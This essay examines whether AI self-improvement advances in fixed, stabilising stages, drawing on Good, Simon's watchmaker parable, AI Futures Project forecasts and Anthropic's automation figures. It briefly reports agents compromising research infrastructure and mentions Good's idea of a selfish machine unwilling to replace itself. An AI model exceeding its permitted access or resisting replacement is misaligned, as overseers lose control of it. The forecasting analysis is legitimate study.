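# Does AI self-improvement proceed in stages, each stabilising before the next?

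## What the staged model claims

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI helps build better AI, which then contributes more to the next round. In the staged model of this process, AI agents (systems that pursue a goal by repeatedly observing and acting) examine themselves and use what they learn to improve their own abilities. In the model, these abilities build up in layers in a set order, and each layer stabilises before work on the next begins.

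Suppose an agent that repairs faults in a large codebase reviews the logs of its failed attempts. It finds that most failures come late in long jobs, after it has lost track of choices it made hours earlier. Its reasoning is adequate and its tools work, so memory is the limit. The agent adds a searchable store of notes to its own software, tests the change on old jobs and keeps it. Over the following weeks, long jobs become as dependable as short ones. In a second review, the agent finds that it now remembers its plans but many of them are poor, so the limit is now the quality of its plans. It collects the successful plans from the note store and trains a new version of its underlying model on them. Once that version is stable, a third review begins. These reviews are an example of system thinking, in which an agent treats its model, tools, workflow and training as one system and changes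 whichever part limits the whole.

The staged model has no founding text or single proponent. Its oldest part, the idea of machines that design better machines, goes back to the 1960s.

### Recursive self-improvement since Good

The mathematician I. J. Good described AI self-improvement in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He started from a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. At many times the expense, he thought, people could probably then build one with that of a baby, and for a little more money they could reach the level of the baby Newton. They would educate this machine, "teach it its own construction" and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good expected an explosive development in science at that point. He allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, but thought the odds were against it.

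Three years later Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the argument its well-known form. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses any person in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design even better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) spells out the repetition that Good left implicit: a first AI creates a second, the second creates a third, and so on. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, described each generation of machines creating more intelligent machines in turn. This argument gives the staged model little beyond the idea of successive generations. Good's premises don't require abilities to arrive in a particular order, or one generation to settle before it designs the next.

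Later writers disagree about how much of the work of developing AI must be done by AI to count as recursive self-improvement. *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines it as an AI system "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, from November 2026, also reserves the term for full automation, and calls the growing delegation of research work to AI "AI R&D automation". Forethought uses the term for everything from people doing almost all the work to AI doing all of it. The broad sense is more useful for testing the staged model, because people still set research priorities at AI companies and the narrow sense would leave almost no record to examine.

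The process also doesn't have to consist of one program rewriting itself. Good suggested in 1962 that a selfish machine might not wish to replace itself with a much better one, in which case people could let it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a loop across a whole system of AI research and development, in which a gain in capability raises research productivity after a delay. On that view, the thing that improves itself is a company together with its models. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" in the phrase refers to, and argues that what a system can do depends on where one draws the boundary around it. This matters for the staged model because, if the agent is only the trained model, the imagined repair agent's note store lies outside it and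 adding the store was not self-improvement.

### Model, harness, improver and generation

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, divide an agent into two main parts. The foundation model is the trained network that reasons, plans and generates text. The harness is the software around it, which supplies workflow, memory, skills, tools and run-time controls. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, regard harness changes as the most concrete form of an agent rewriting itself, because an agent can inspect and edit its own harness. In the repair agent's case, the note store changed the harness and the retraining changed the model.

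The improver is whatever proposes, tests, selects and applies the changes. Liu and colleagues write one round of improvement as

Xₖ₊₁ = Iₖ(Xₖ; Φₖ)

where k counts versions, X is the part under change, Φ is the feedback that guides the change (test results, human ratings, another model's verdicts) and I is the improver. X can be the model, the harness, the environment in which the agent works, or the improver itself. If I stays the same from round to round, the equation describes ordinary repeated optimisation, which does not by itself amount to recursive improvement, as Wen (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a separate survey, points out. Recursion enters when I changes as well.

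That can happen without anyone planning it. When a model also writes the code for training its successor, each new model is part of a new improver. The new improver may not be a better one, however. Liu and colleagues stress that getting better at solving tasks does not necessarily make a system better at producing further gains. For example, an agent could become excellent at repairing software without getting any better at identifying what limits its own performance.

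One full pass around the loop is a generation, and the time it takes is the generation time. A generation is a smaller unit than a stage. The repair agent might make thirty successive edits to its note store, each tested and kept, and still be partway through its memory stage.

### Four claims that can fail separately

The philosophy paper *Against the singularity hypothesis* splits the idea of an intelligence explosion into a quantity, a claim that it will grow at an accelerating rate, and a claim that this growth will cause a discontinuity in human history. The staged model can similarly be divided into four claims, each of which observation could contradict separately.

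| Claim | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed order | Separate systems with different starting points gain the same abilities in the same sequence, and attempts to skip a step fail | Systems gain the same abilities in different sequences, or several at once |
| Stability between stages | An interval follows each gain, and the next stage begins only after the gain has settled | The next stage begins while the last gain is still unsettled, and progress continues anyway |
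| Agents as the drivers | Gains continue when agents choose the changes, and later improvers outdo earlier ones | Gains depend on people's choices, or an unchanged improver does just as well |
| Later layers rest on earlier ones | Taking away the earlier gain weakens or prevents the later one | The later gain arrives just as readily without the earlier one |

Each of these claims can be true without the others. If engineers always tune the harness before they retrain the model, the changes come in a fixed order even though no agent is driving them. Layers can also build on one another continuously, without any of them stabilising.

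The claim about order is the hardest to test at present. We cannot tell from one system's history whether its sequence was necessary or accidental, and if experimenters chose the sequence, we learn only what they chose. Published lists of stages do not show that the order is necessary. Liu and colleagues, for example, arrange the field into seven milestones but call them "interrelated" and note that the parts of an agent may evolve jointly. Testing the order would require following individual systems over time. Chen and colleagues mapped 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and knew of no measurement among them that would track a single system as it improves its outputs, then its evaluator (whatever scores the results), then its research method.

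A rising score is weak evidence that agents drive the process. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, explain that a loop whose improver never changes can still produce a better final system, gains that accumulate over rounds, and gains that recur when someone reruns the whole loop. To isolate the improver's effect, experimenters can run a swap test, in which they apply an earlier and a later improver to the same starting system, with the same budget, and compare the resulting systems. Of 26 studies that claimed a better improvement procedure, only four compared earlier and later procedures this way.

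Liu and colleagues describe two comparisons between an updated improver and an older one. With MetaRSI-v1, the updated improver added 7.2 points in the second round, while the older one added 4.9. Over five rounds the totals were 26.2 and 20.7, and the gain per round shrank in both cases. With AIDE², an automated research agent, the two improvers scored almost the same, at about 0.780 and 0.782. So an improver can get better in a particular setting, but one success and one tie are weak evidence for a general claim.

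Making the improver better doesn't settle who chooses the direction. Anthropic gave Claude agents an open problem, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, and scored them on how much of the gap they closed between a known floor and ceiling. The agents closed 97% of the gap, while two human researchers closed roughly 23% in about a week, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric. Salvaggio cites an experiment from the summer of 2026 in which agents did less well. They received research questions from unpublished papers and had to design the experiments, run them and evaluate the results, which the papers' human authors then graded. The agents handled the engineering but kept pursuing approaches that had obviously failed. The staged model requires more than skilled pursuit of a given goal, because the imagined repair agent chose its own target twice.

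Experimenters can test whether a later layer depends on an earlier one by withholding what the earlier one contributes. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) considers an improver that turns records of failure into repair procedures and accumulates knowledge from them. A frozen-knowledge control keeps the improver but withholds what it learned from earlier repairs. If the new procedures are equally good, the later ability did not depend on the earlier learning. A fixed-improver control leaves the original improver unrevised while the rest of the system improves. This tests whether revising the improver contributed to later gains, but it cannot identify the knowledge responsible. Showing that an earlier layer speeds up a later one supports a much weaker claim than showing that the later one could not arise without it.

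### Three meanings of "stabilise"

The claim that each stage stabilises before the next is ambiguous, because "stabilise" can mean three things and evidence for one may be irrelevant to the others.

A plateau is a period in which capability stops rising, or nearly stops. Anthropic describes a plateau as one possible future, in which the exponential trends turn out to be S-curves and progress flattens until someone finds a new idea, such as a replacement for the Transformer, the network design behind current frontier models. The company thinks this unlikely and has not yet seen the trends slow. However, the number of lines of code merged per engineer per day at Anthropic stayed constant from 2021 to 2024. Claude improved over several generations in those years, so anyone claiming a plateau has to specify which measure they mean.

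Consolidation means that a gain becomes reliable and reusable, whether or not progress slows. For example, an agent consolidates a good repair by saving it as a tested skill that every later run can call. Finding the repair once is not enough. Chen and colleagues' survey of 1,250 papers distinguishes improvements by whether they persist. An improved answer is lost when the episode ends, while changes to the harness accumulate indefinitely. Reliability also shows up in success rates. On the most open-ended coding tasks at Anthropic, another Claude model judged that Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, compared with about 26% six months earlier. Several new models arrived during those months, so reliability on this kind of task rose quickly without a pause in development.

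In a deliberate pause, developers or the AI itself hold back the next step until they have finished their checks. Turing Post reports that, after agents compromised research infrastructure, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models intended for deployment and used the time to harden its training environments. A pause could also cover the whole industry. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic wants a verifiable mechanism for a global pause to exist before AI can build itself. Because a pause is a decision, it isn't evidence that the technology would have levelled off by itself, although someone who sees only released models could easily mistake it for a plateau.

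The repair agent's quiet weeks were a period of consolidation. They would also count as a plateau only if the agent's best performance had stopped rising during that time.

### Stages and labels

For the staged model to hold, the boundaries between stages must be real changes in how self-improvement proceeds, which an observer could find in the data without being told the stages' names. Heated water crosses a boundary of this kind when it boils, but not when it goes from cool to warm, because "warm" is only a label for part of a smooth curve.

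Anthropic provides evidence for both readings. Its essay divides the company's history into named phases, from people writing code unaided to agents that delegate hours of work to other agents. But it also reports that the length of task AI can reliably complete has been doubling roughly every four months, with no sign of levelling off, and on that measure the phases look like labels on a continuous trend. The slope of code output per engineer, by contrast, steepened in 2025, when Claude began to run code as well as suggest it, and again in 2026, when models began to work unsupervised for longer. These changes are better candidates for real boundaries because they coincide with changes in how the work gets done, though Anthropic warns that lines of code overstate productivity. The staged model predicts a flat period before each change, but only the 2025 change followed one, and output was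 already climbing before the 2026 change.

A stage could also be defined by how the system improves, not only by how fast. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) classifies retained changes by whether they alter the way the system produces its next improvement. By that standard, a repair agent that adds a hundredth note to its store is still in the same stage. It enters a new one when it starts to rewrite the procedure it uses to find its own faults, even if its scores rise no faster than before.

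## Whether the stages come in a fixed order

Self-improvement follows a fixed order only if something keeps later abilities from arriving before earlier ones. Several published sequences might supply such a constraint, though they put different things in order. Yudkowsky's *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002) orders the functions that make up a mind. Turchin's *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety* (2018) orders the parts of an AI that it could improve. Liu and colleagues sort research on self-improving agents into seven milestones. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, is built around the research skills that AI takes over from people. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, orders whole industries.

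| Source | Sequence | Reason for the sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Code, sensory modalities, concepts, thoughts, deliberation | Evolution could build only on functions that already existed |
| Turchin | Hardware, learning, code, goal system | These are the layers of an AI's structure, not steps in time |
| Liu and colleagues | Refining outputs, training the model, changing the harness, creating new environments, automating feedback, evolving agent and environment together, recursive self-improvement | Each milestone widens what a system can change and keep |
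| AI Futures Project | Coding, research taste (skill at choosing experiments and learning from them), intelligence explosion | AI will probably match people at coding before it matches the best of them at research taste |
| Davidson and colleagues | Software, chip technology, chip production | Software is the easiest to automate and has the shortest delays |

None of these sequences requires capability to stop rising between stages. Some have a much firmer order than others, because the reasons for the order differ.

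### Prerequisites

In Yudkowsky's account, general intelligence comes from many specialised subsystems that depend on one another. Evolution has no foresight, so an adaptation that needs an earlier one can spread only once the earlier one is common. Humans therefore acquired these subsystems in layers. Yudkowsky gives the example of an eye that needs five independent genes, one each for the retina, lens, cornea, iris and optic nerve. If 20% of a population carries each gene, only one individual in 3,125 has a complete eye, so an adaptation that relied on complete eyes would almost never benefit its carrier.

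Engineers don't have this constraint, because they can plan several parts together and install them as one upgrade. Yudkowsky therefore expected a designed AI to start with all its subsystems in primitive form, already working together, and to use whatever intelligence it had to build the rest. If he is right, the layered order comes from the way evolution searches, and designed minds don't have to follow it.

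Some self-improving agents, however, do search more like evolution does. Suppose the repair agent keeps a change only if it immediately raises the score on old jobs. A planning method that works only with a good memory would fail that test while the memory was poor, so memory would have to improve first. If the agent could test both changes together, it could start with either. An order that looks like a law of intelligence may therefore result from the agent's rule for accepting changes.

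Turchin's levels give even less reason to expect a fixed order. They contain about thirty sublevels, and Turchin expects the returns on each level to diminish while gains on different levels multiply. Multiplied gains give the same total in any order, so a 10% gain on each of thirty sublevels would multiply to about seventeenfold whichever came first. Diminishing returns give an agent a reason to leave one level for another, but it can leave gradually and come back.

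Turchin also says that self-improvement can begin only if the AI has a model of itself, can access and understand its own source code, and has concluded that its goals call for improvement. The need for a self-model supports the staged model's idea that agents begin by examining themselves. However, all three conditions must hold at the outset, so they form a threshold and not a series of stages. Turchin thinks that a system without general intelligence could begin improving itself if it were good enough at writing code, and cites Eurisko, an early program by Douglas Lenat that modified its own problem-solving rules.

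Liu and colleagues order their milestones partly by what carries over from one task to the next. Refining an output comes first because an agent can draft, criticise and revise an answer without changing the system itself. The gain usually ends with the task, and models that correct themselves without outside evidence sometimes make their answers worse. To make gains last, researchers can train experience into the model or store it in the harness.

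The survey places model training before harness changes, but the two run in parallel and each can depend on the other. Toolformer, a model, learned to call software tools from examples of such calls, so the tools had to exist before its training. Memory-R1 learned through training how to store and retrieve notes, which is useful only to an agent with a memory in its harness. R-Zero alternates between training a "Challenger" that invents tasks and a "Solver" that attempts them. It therefore creates new tasks (the fourth milestone) during model training (the second). Since existing systems already depart from the survey's order, that order cannot be required, though it may still be a sensible way to explain the field.

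### Coding before research taste

The AI Futures Model comes closest to a timetable. Its first stage ends with an Automated Coder, an AI that could replace an AI company's entire coding staff. The second ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher, an AI that can do all of the company's AI research and development and whose research taste matches the best human researcher's. In the third stage, AI improves itself without needing people and approaches the limits of intelligence. It may reach superintelligence during this stage. The AI Futures Project defines a superintelligent AI as one that is ahead of the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, by twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional.

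Faster coding lets a project run its experiments sooner, and better taste lets it choose better experiments and learn more from each. The length of the second stage depends on how much automated coding speeds up research, how good the AI's taste is when coding becomes fully automated, and how fast taste improves after that. The model therefore assumes that taste improves throughout the coding stage. A company whose AI had nearly expert taste when it automated coding would pass through the second stage quickly.

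The same formulas apply to all three stages, so the milestones mark points in one continuous process. After the Automated Coder, further gains in coding matter less and less because the project runs short of computing power for experiments, and taste becomes more important. Progress does not have to stop for this shift to happen. Coding can also keep improving after its milestone, which compares AI working alone with human coders working alone. A company that reached it could still gain by keeping its engineers and improving its coding agents.

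In the model, the intelligence explosion can slow down. With median settings, if only taste improved after full automation, each doubling of AI's contribution to the speed of research would take 20% longer than the one before. In 38% of simulations, the doublings would get faster instead. Some simulated explosions stall and need more computing power to reach superintelligence. This slowdown comes after full automation, so it is not a pause between the coding and taste stages.

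In December 2025, Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, used the model to estimate the time from an Automated Coder to superintelligence. The model gave a 26% chance of less than a year and a 43% chance of less than three years. Lifland raised these figures to 30% and 60% after allowing for factors the model left out, such as the automation of hardware research.

The group has revised its forecasts several times since. In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). One reason was faster growth in time horizons, the length of task that an AI completes half the time, as measured by the evaluation group METR. Another was that Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the time horizon needed for an Automated Coder from three years to one, at an 80% success rate.

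By August the dates had moved only slightly earlier, but the forecasters had changed how they identified the end of the first stage. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) considered it unclear which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. They added two measures, revenue and how much AI speeds up software engineers, and preferred the speed-up. Because the end of the stage depends on the measure chosen, it is hard to treat as a natural break in the process.

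Their latest forecast, from November 10, 2026, is much more aggressive. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. So the two milestones could easily fall within a year of each other, leaving little time for the first to stabilise before the second.

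The main reason for the revision was a METR estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice the historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused roughly 80% of the acceleration, and Lifland and colleagues calculated from this that AI was speeding up progress 1.7 times. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. To revise their forecast, they kept only the simulations that matched the new figure. In these, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027, and AI in September 2026 typically had the research taste of a median researcher. They inferred that level of taste from the pace of progress, and nobody had measured it directly. The group's simpler extrapolations gave later dates, from July 2027 to mid-2028.

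It is also possible to forecast the automation of AI research without separating coding from taste at all. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, which Thomas Kwa wrote in February 2026, has eight parameters where the AI Futures Model has 33. Its central equation is

S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α · C^ζ · S^(1 − β)

Here S is the efficiency of AI software and S′ is the rate at which it grows. L is human labour, C is computing power and f is the fraction of research tasks that AI has automated. The exponents α and ζ set the returns to labour and computing power, and β sets how much harder further improvements become. People work only on the tasks that remain, so automating half the tasks doubles the labour available for each of the others, and automating 95% multiplies it by twenty.

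The automated fraction f follows an S-shaped curve as AI becomes more capable, with no point at which one skill finishes and another begins. Under Kwa's assumptions, going from 50% to 73% automation takes a 4.5-fold to 67-fold increase in effective compute, which combines computing power with software efficiency. A second increase by the same factor brings automation to about 88%, and a third to about 95%. The fraction approaches 100% without reaching it, and the median simulation passes 99% around 2032.

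Kwa left out a separate measure of taste because early taste seemed continuous with the planning that coding already requires. This is plausible for everyday work, since a programmer who decides which of three possible causes of a crash to test first is already choosing an experiment. But Kwa's model ignores later, superhuman taste, so it cannot forecast how fast progress would go once AI surpassed the best researchers, and Kwa doesn't use it for that. The model also can't be tested against data from before 2025, because there was too little automation then. METR and the AI Futures Project thus agree that AI can take over nearly all of AI research without any pause between skills. They differ on whether taste deserves its own stage, which matters mostly for what happens afterwards.

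### Time lags

Time lags are a stronger reason to expect the stages in a fixed order than the supposed difference between skills. Davidson and colleagues describe three feedback loops through which AI could improve AI. In the software loop, AI develops better training methods, data and other software, which produce more capable AI. In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips, and in the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chips.

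Software will probably be automated first because the work is entirely virtual, and AI companies already have access to their own workflows and can generate the data they need. Chip research is harder to automate because much of the knowledge is held at other companies and passed from master to apprentice, the tasks are more varied, and testing an idea often requires a physical experiment. Chip production requires physical work throughout the supply chain, from mining to running factories, and robotics has progressed relatively slowly.

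The loops also run at different speeds. Training a new leading model takes about three months, though developers can improve an existing one much faster by fine-tuning it. New chip technology takes many months to reach factories and then data centres, and by one rough estimate manufacturers need about a year to produce as many AI chips as already exist. New chip factories take years to build. If AI automated software and chip research on the same day, the software loop could complete about four rounds while manufacturers were still producing the first large stock of better chips. Software would lead even though neither kind of research had to wait for the other to finish.

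This argument makes the order likely but not necessary. Davidson and colleagues accept that the loops could in principle begin in any order, and they expect earlier loops to keep running when later ones start. A company in a hurry would first use the improvements with the shortest delays, and as these ran out it would shift its efforts to the next shortest. This resembles the staged model, but the company moves on when returns fall and doesn't have to wait until software is reliable. It might also have to return to software later, because better chips make room for software improvements designed for them, so a software loop that had slowed down could speed up again.

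Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) also reject a single sequence of stages. In *From AGI to ASI*, they describe four routes by which AI might get from human-level ability to superintelligence, meaning a system more capable than large organisations of people. The routes are scaling up existing methods, shifting to a new paradigm, combining many agents into collectives, and recursive improvement. The four may proceed in parallel.

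The past decade gives some support for overlapping stages. Genewein and colleagues estimate that hardware improvements have raised computing power per dollar by a factor of about 1.5 a year, while spending on hardware has grown by a factor of about 2.5 and algorithmic efficiency by a factor of about three. Together these give roughly elevenfold growth a year in effective compute, which the team rounds down to ten. Companies bought more chips while algorithms were still improving, so AI can advance through several sources at once, without any of them settling first. But most of this growth happened before AI did much AI research, so it cannot show that self-improvement will follow the same pattern.

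### How bottlenecks move

Even when several things improve at once, people tend to notice one limit at a time, and this can make progress look like a sequence of stages. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, explains how the limit moves. If a fraction p of a job becomes s times faster while the rest stays the same, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

A research project might take 100 hours, half spent coding and half spent deciding what to try and what the results mean. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, coding takes 5 hours and judgement still takes 50, so the whole project is only about 1.8 times faster. If coding had been 90 of the 100 hours, the project would take 9 hours of coding and 10 of judgement, making it about 5.3 times faster. Even if coding took no time, the project would be only twice as fast in the first case and ten times as fast in the second. Kwa's model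 applies the same law when automated tasks take almost no time.

In the 55-hour project, doubling the speed of coding again would save two and a half hours, while doubling the speed of judgement would save 25. Anyone trying to speed up the project therefore has more to gain from working on judgement, even if the coding agent still makes mistakes and could become much faster. In the project with 90 hours of coding, judgement takes more time than coding once coding is more than nine times faster. These turning points depend on how much of each kind of work there is, not on whether coding has reached a plateau or become reliable, except that repairing bad code would add hours to the job.

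The bottleneck can also move back. If better judgement cut the time spent on judgement from 10 hours to five, the remaining 9 hours of coding would again be the larger share, and the next improvement should go there. An agent that thought about itself as a system, as the repair agent does, might alternate between improving the same two abilities many times. Another agent with a different mix of work would switch at different points, so the order that comes from following the bottleneck is not the same for every system.

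Amdahl's law fits real research only loosely. It assumes that fast work cannot stand in for slow work, but faster coding lets a team run more experiments, which can partly make up for choosing them badly. Labour is also only one input to progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that a company's staff would have to work about five times faster to double its overall rate of AI progress. Its author interprets the AI Futures Project's model as requiring them to work about eight times faster. Both figures suggest that a large gain in one part of research produces a much smaller gain overall.

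By mid-2026, Anthropic reported that human review had become a new bottleneck because its engineers were merging code faster than people could comfortably review it. Employees also had far more ideas and tools than the company could pursue. Anthropic also used Claude to review code. In a retrospective test, a Claude reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's chat service before they reached users.

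Two months later the scarce resource was human attention. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Staff responded by building tools to monitor the agents, and hiring managers came to value autonomy and judgement more, relative to technical expertise. People moved to the slow part of the work while AI coding was still improving.

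### Coding and judgement at Anthropic

In the AI Futures Model, coding matures before research taste. Anthropic's figures from June 2026 can be used to compare the two over roughly the same period.

| What Anthropic measured | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the company's merged code that Claude wrote | Low single digits before February 2025 | More than 80% in May 2026 |
| Speed-up that Claude achieved on code for training a small model | About 3 times in May 2025 | About 52 times in April 2026 |
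| How often Claude proposed a better next step than a researcher whose own choice was weak | 51% with the best model of November 2025 | 64% with the best model of April 2026 |

The share of code written by Claude doesn't measure the quality of its work. Many employees thought Claude's code was still worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026. The amount of merged code per engineer rose eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, though this measure overstates productivity. In a March 2026 survey of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would have without AI, but Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

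The speed-up test is closer to research, because Claude has to propose a change, run the code, time it and try again. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make the same code four times faster. But people set the goal and the measure of success in advance. The result also depends on how inefficient the original code was, so a 52-fold gain here does not mean that Anthropic trains its models 52 times faster.

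To test judgement, Anthropic collected 129 moments from real research sessions between January and March 2026 in which a researcher had taken a direction that led away from the eventual solution. Several Claude models saw the session up to that point and proposed a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. The share of moments in which the model's step was judged better rose from 51% to 64%. This is modest evidence, because the difference is only about 17 moments, and Anthropic chose all 129 because the researcher's decision was poor.

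Anthropic ran the same test on 127 other moments in which the researcher had already made a strong choice, and the judge preferred the models' proposals only about 20% of the time. So Claude often notices a better direction when an expert has missed one, but the 64% does not mean that it generally has better research judgement than Anthropic's staff. Anthropic gave only an overall figure for the strong moments, not a trend across models, so it is unclear whether Claude was catching up with researchers at their best.

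Judgement nevertheless began to improve while coding was still far from consolidated and had not reached a plateau. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks was only about 26% in late 2025, then rose steeply over the six months to May 2026. Next-step choices improved during those same months.

By spring 2026 Claude could outperform skilled people at speeding up a given piece of code, but Anthropic still saw large gaps in its ability to choose goals. One likely reason is that a computer can time a program and check its output within minutes, whereas it may take weeks to learn whether a research question was worth asking. The company suggests that AI might acquire research taste after lacking it for a time, as happened with explaining jokes. If so, coding and taste would follow similar curves, with taste starting later or rising more slowly. Their order would be predictable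 even though neither had to finish developing before the other began.

These figures also cannot show whether better coding caused better judgement, because the same model, Claude Mythos Preview, achieved both the 52-fold speed-up and the 64% result. Each new model improves in many abilities at once. To test whether later layers rest on earlier ones, a company would need to compare its new model with a version that had the new coding skill but the old judgement, and it has no such version.

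More recent figures cover all of Anthropic's AI research rather than particular tests. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking how much of this work AI performs. 杨's *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作*, a Chinese news report on the release, gives the results by level of automation. AI "leads" when it does most of the work while people give high-level instructions and supervise. Claude led less than 1% of the work in February 2026 and about 26% in August. By then, more than 90% of the work had reached at least the lower "collaborates" level, and Claude ran none of it fully autonomously.

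Claude had taken the lead in a quarter of the work while up to a tenth had not yet reached collaboration, so the company as a whole did not complete one level before starting the next. A single kind of work, such as debugging training runs, may still have gone through the levels in order, but company-wide totals don't show whether it did.

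## Why complex systems are built from stable parts

The best theoretical argument for building in layers comes from Herbert Simon, a social scientist who also helped found AI research. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) asked how organisms and other complex systems could arise from simple elements in the time available. He argued that they form much faster if there are stable intermediate forms, meaning partly finished systems that hold together while the rest is still missing.

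### The two watchmakers

Simon illustrated this with a parable about two watchmakers, Hora, who prospers, and Tempus, who loses the shop. Their watches each have about 1,000 parts, and customers keep telephoning both of them. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls to pieces and Tempus has to start again. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger subassembly, and makes a watch from ten of the larger ones, so Hora loses only the subassembly in hand when the phone rings.

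Suppose there is a 1% chance of an interruption at each step. Tempus needs 1,000 steps in a row without one, and the probability of that is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 43 in a million. Tempus will therefore make about 23,000 attempts, which last 100 steps each on average. Hora has to complete 111 subassemblies (100 small ones, ten larger ones and the watch itself), but about 90% of attempts at each succeed. The mathematician JoAnne Growney, in *Planning for Interruptions* (1982), derived a formula for the expected number of steps:

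T = (s/p) × [1/(1 − p)ᵁ − 1]

Here s is the number of subassemblies, U is the number of steps in each, and p is the chance of an interruption at each step. For Tempus, s is 1 and U is 1,000, which gives about 2,316,000 steps. For Hora, s is 111 and U is 10, which gives about 1,174 steps, of which only 64 are repeated work. Tempus therefore takes almost 2,000 times as long as Hora.

Simon estimated 4,000 times. The difference comes from one factor in his calculation. He compared the work each watchmaker loses in an interrupted attempt, 100 parts for Tempus and five for Hora, and got a ratio of 20. But most of Hora's attempts succeed and take the full ten steps, so his average attempt lasts about 9.6 steps. The factor should therefore be about 10.5, which roughly halves the final ratio. An earlier version of the model, in Growney (1981), gives 39,000 because it compares only the steps each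 watchmaker wastes. Simon warned against taking his estimate seriously and cared more about the general lesson.

The size of the advantage depends heavily on how often work fails. Growney's formula gives these totals for other rates of interruption:

| Chance of interruption at each step | Steps without subassemblies | Steps with subassemblies |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | About 30 billion | 1,243 |
| 1% | About 2.3 million | 1,174 |
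| 0.1% | 1,720 | 1,116 |
| 0.01% | 1,052 | 1,111 |

At the lowest rate Tempus is slightly faster, because Hora spends 110 extra steps joining subassemblies. Growney also points out that the parable leaves out the time Hora must have spent designing a watch that could be made this way.

### Saved versions of an agent

A self-improving agent is in a similar position to the watchmakers if a change to its own code or training can break it. Suppose an agent needs to make 1,000 successive edits, each with a 1% chance of damaging it so badly that it must go back to its last saved version. If it has kept only the original, it will need about 2.3 million edits on average. If it saves a working version after every ten edits, it will need about 1,057, and if it saves one after every edit, about 1,010. Some experimental agents already keep archives of their earlier versions.

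An agent gains less from saving often when it has to test each version thoroughly first. Growney considered a similar trade-off for a project of 100 steps with a 5% chance of interruption at each. If every extra subtask adds a tenth of a step of planning, the best plan has 50 subtasks of two steps each. If it adds ten steps, the same formula gives about seven subtasks. An agent should likewise work in longer stretches when testing takes more work and in shorter ones when edits fail more often, so its stages would have no natural length.

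The watchmaker argument is therefore a good reason to expect consolidation, but no reason to expect a plateau. Hora starts the next subassembly as soon as the last one holds together. Hora also doesn't have to finish one layer before starting the next, and can join the first ten small subassemblies into a larger one while the parts for the other ninety are still loose. Each larger subassembly only has to come after its own components.

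Another of Simon's examples does not require even this much order. A safe has ten dials with 100 settings each, so a thief who tries combinations blindly can expect to need about 50 billion billion attempts. If the lock is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the thief needs only about 500. Each correct dial is a stable gain that the thief never has to touch again, but the thief can set the dials in any order. The search is so much shorter because the click identifies a correct setting before the safe opens. The equivalent for a self-improving agent is a test that can identify a good change before the whole system is finished.

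Real tests are often slow, and some faults appear only after days of use. Even then, an agent that can undo its changes can progress faster by building on each one immediately than by waiting to see whether it works. Suppose it makes one change a day, 1% of its changes are faulty, and each fault takes seven days to appear. If it waits after every change, each successful change takes about eight days. If it carries on, and discards a faulty change and everything built on it when the fault appears, each successful change takes about 1.1 days on average. Carrying on is still faster if half the changes are faulty, at nine days against 16. Waiting becomes worthwhile when the agent can't undo the damage, for example because the faulty version has deleted the saved copies or harmed someone outside the system. This is a reason to pause before dangerous changes, but not at every stage.

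### Layers in evolution

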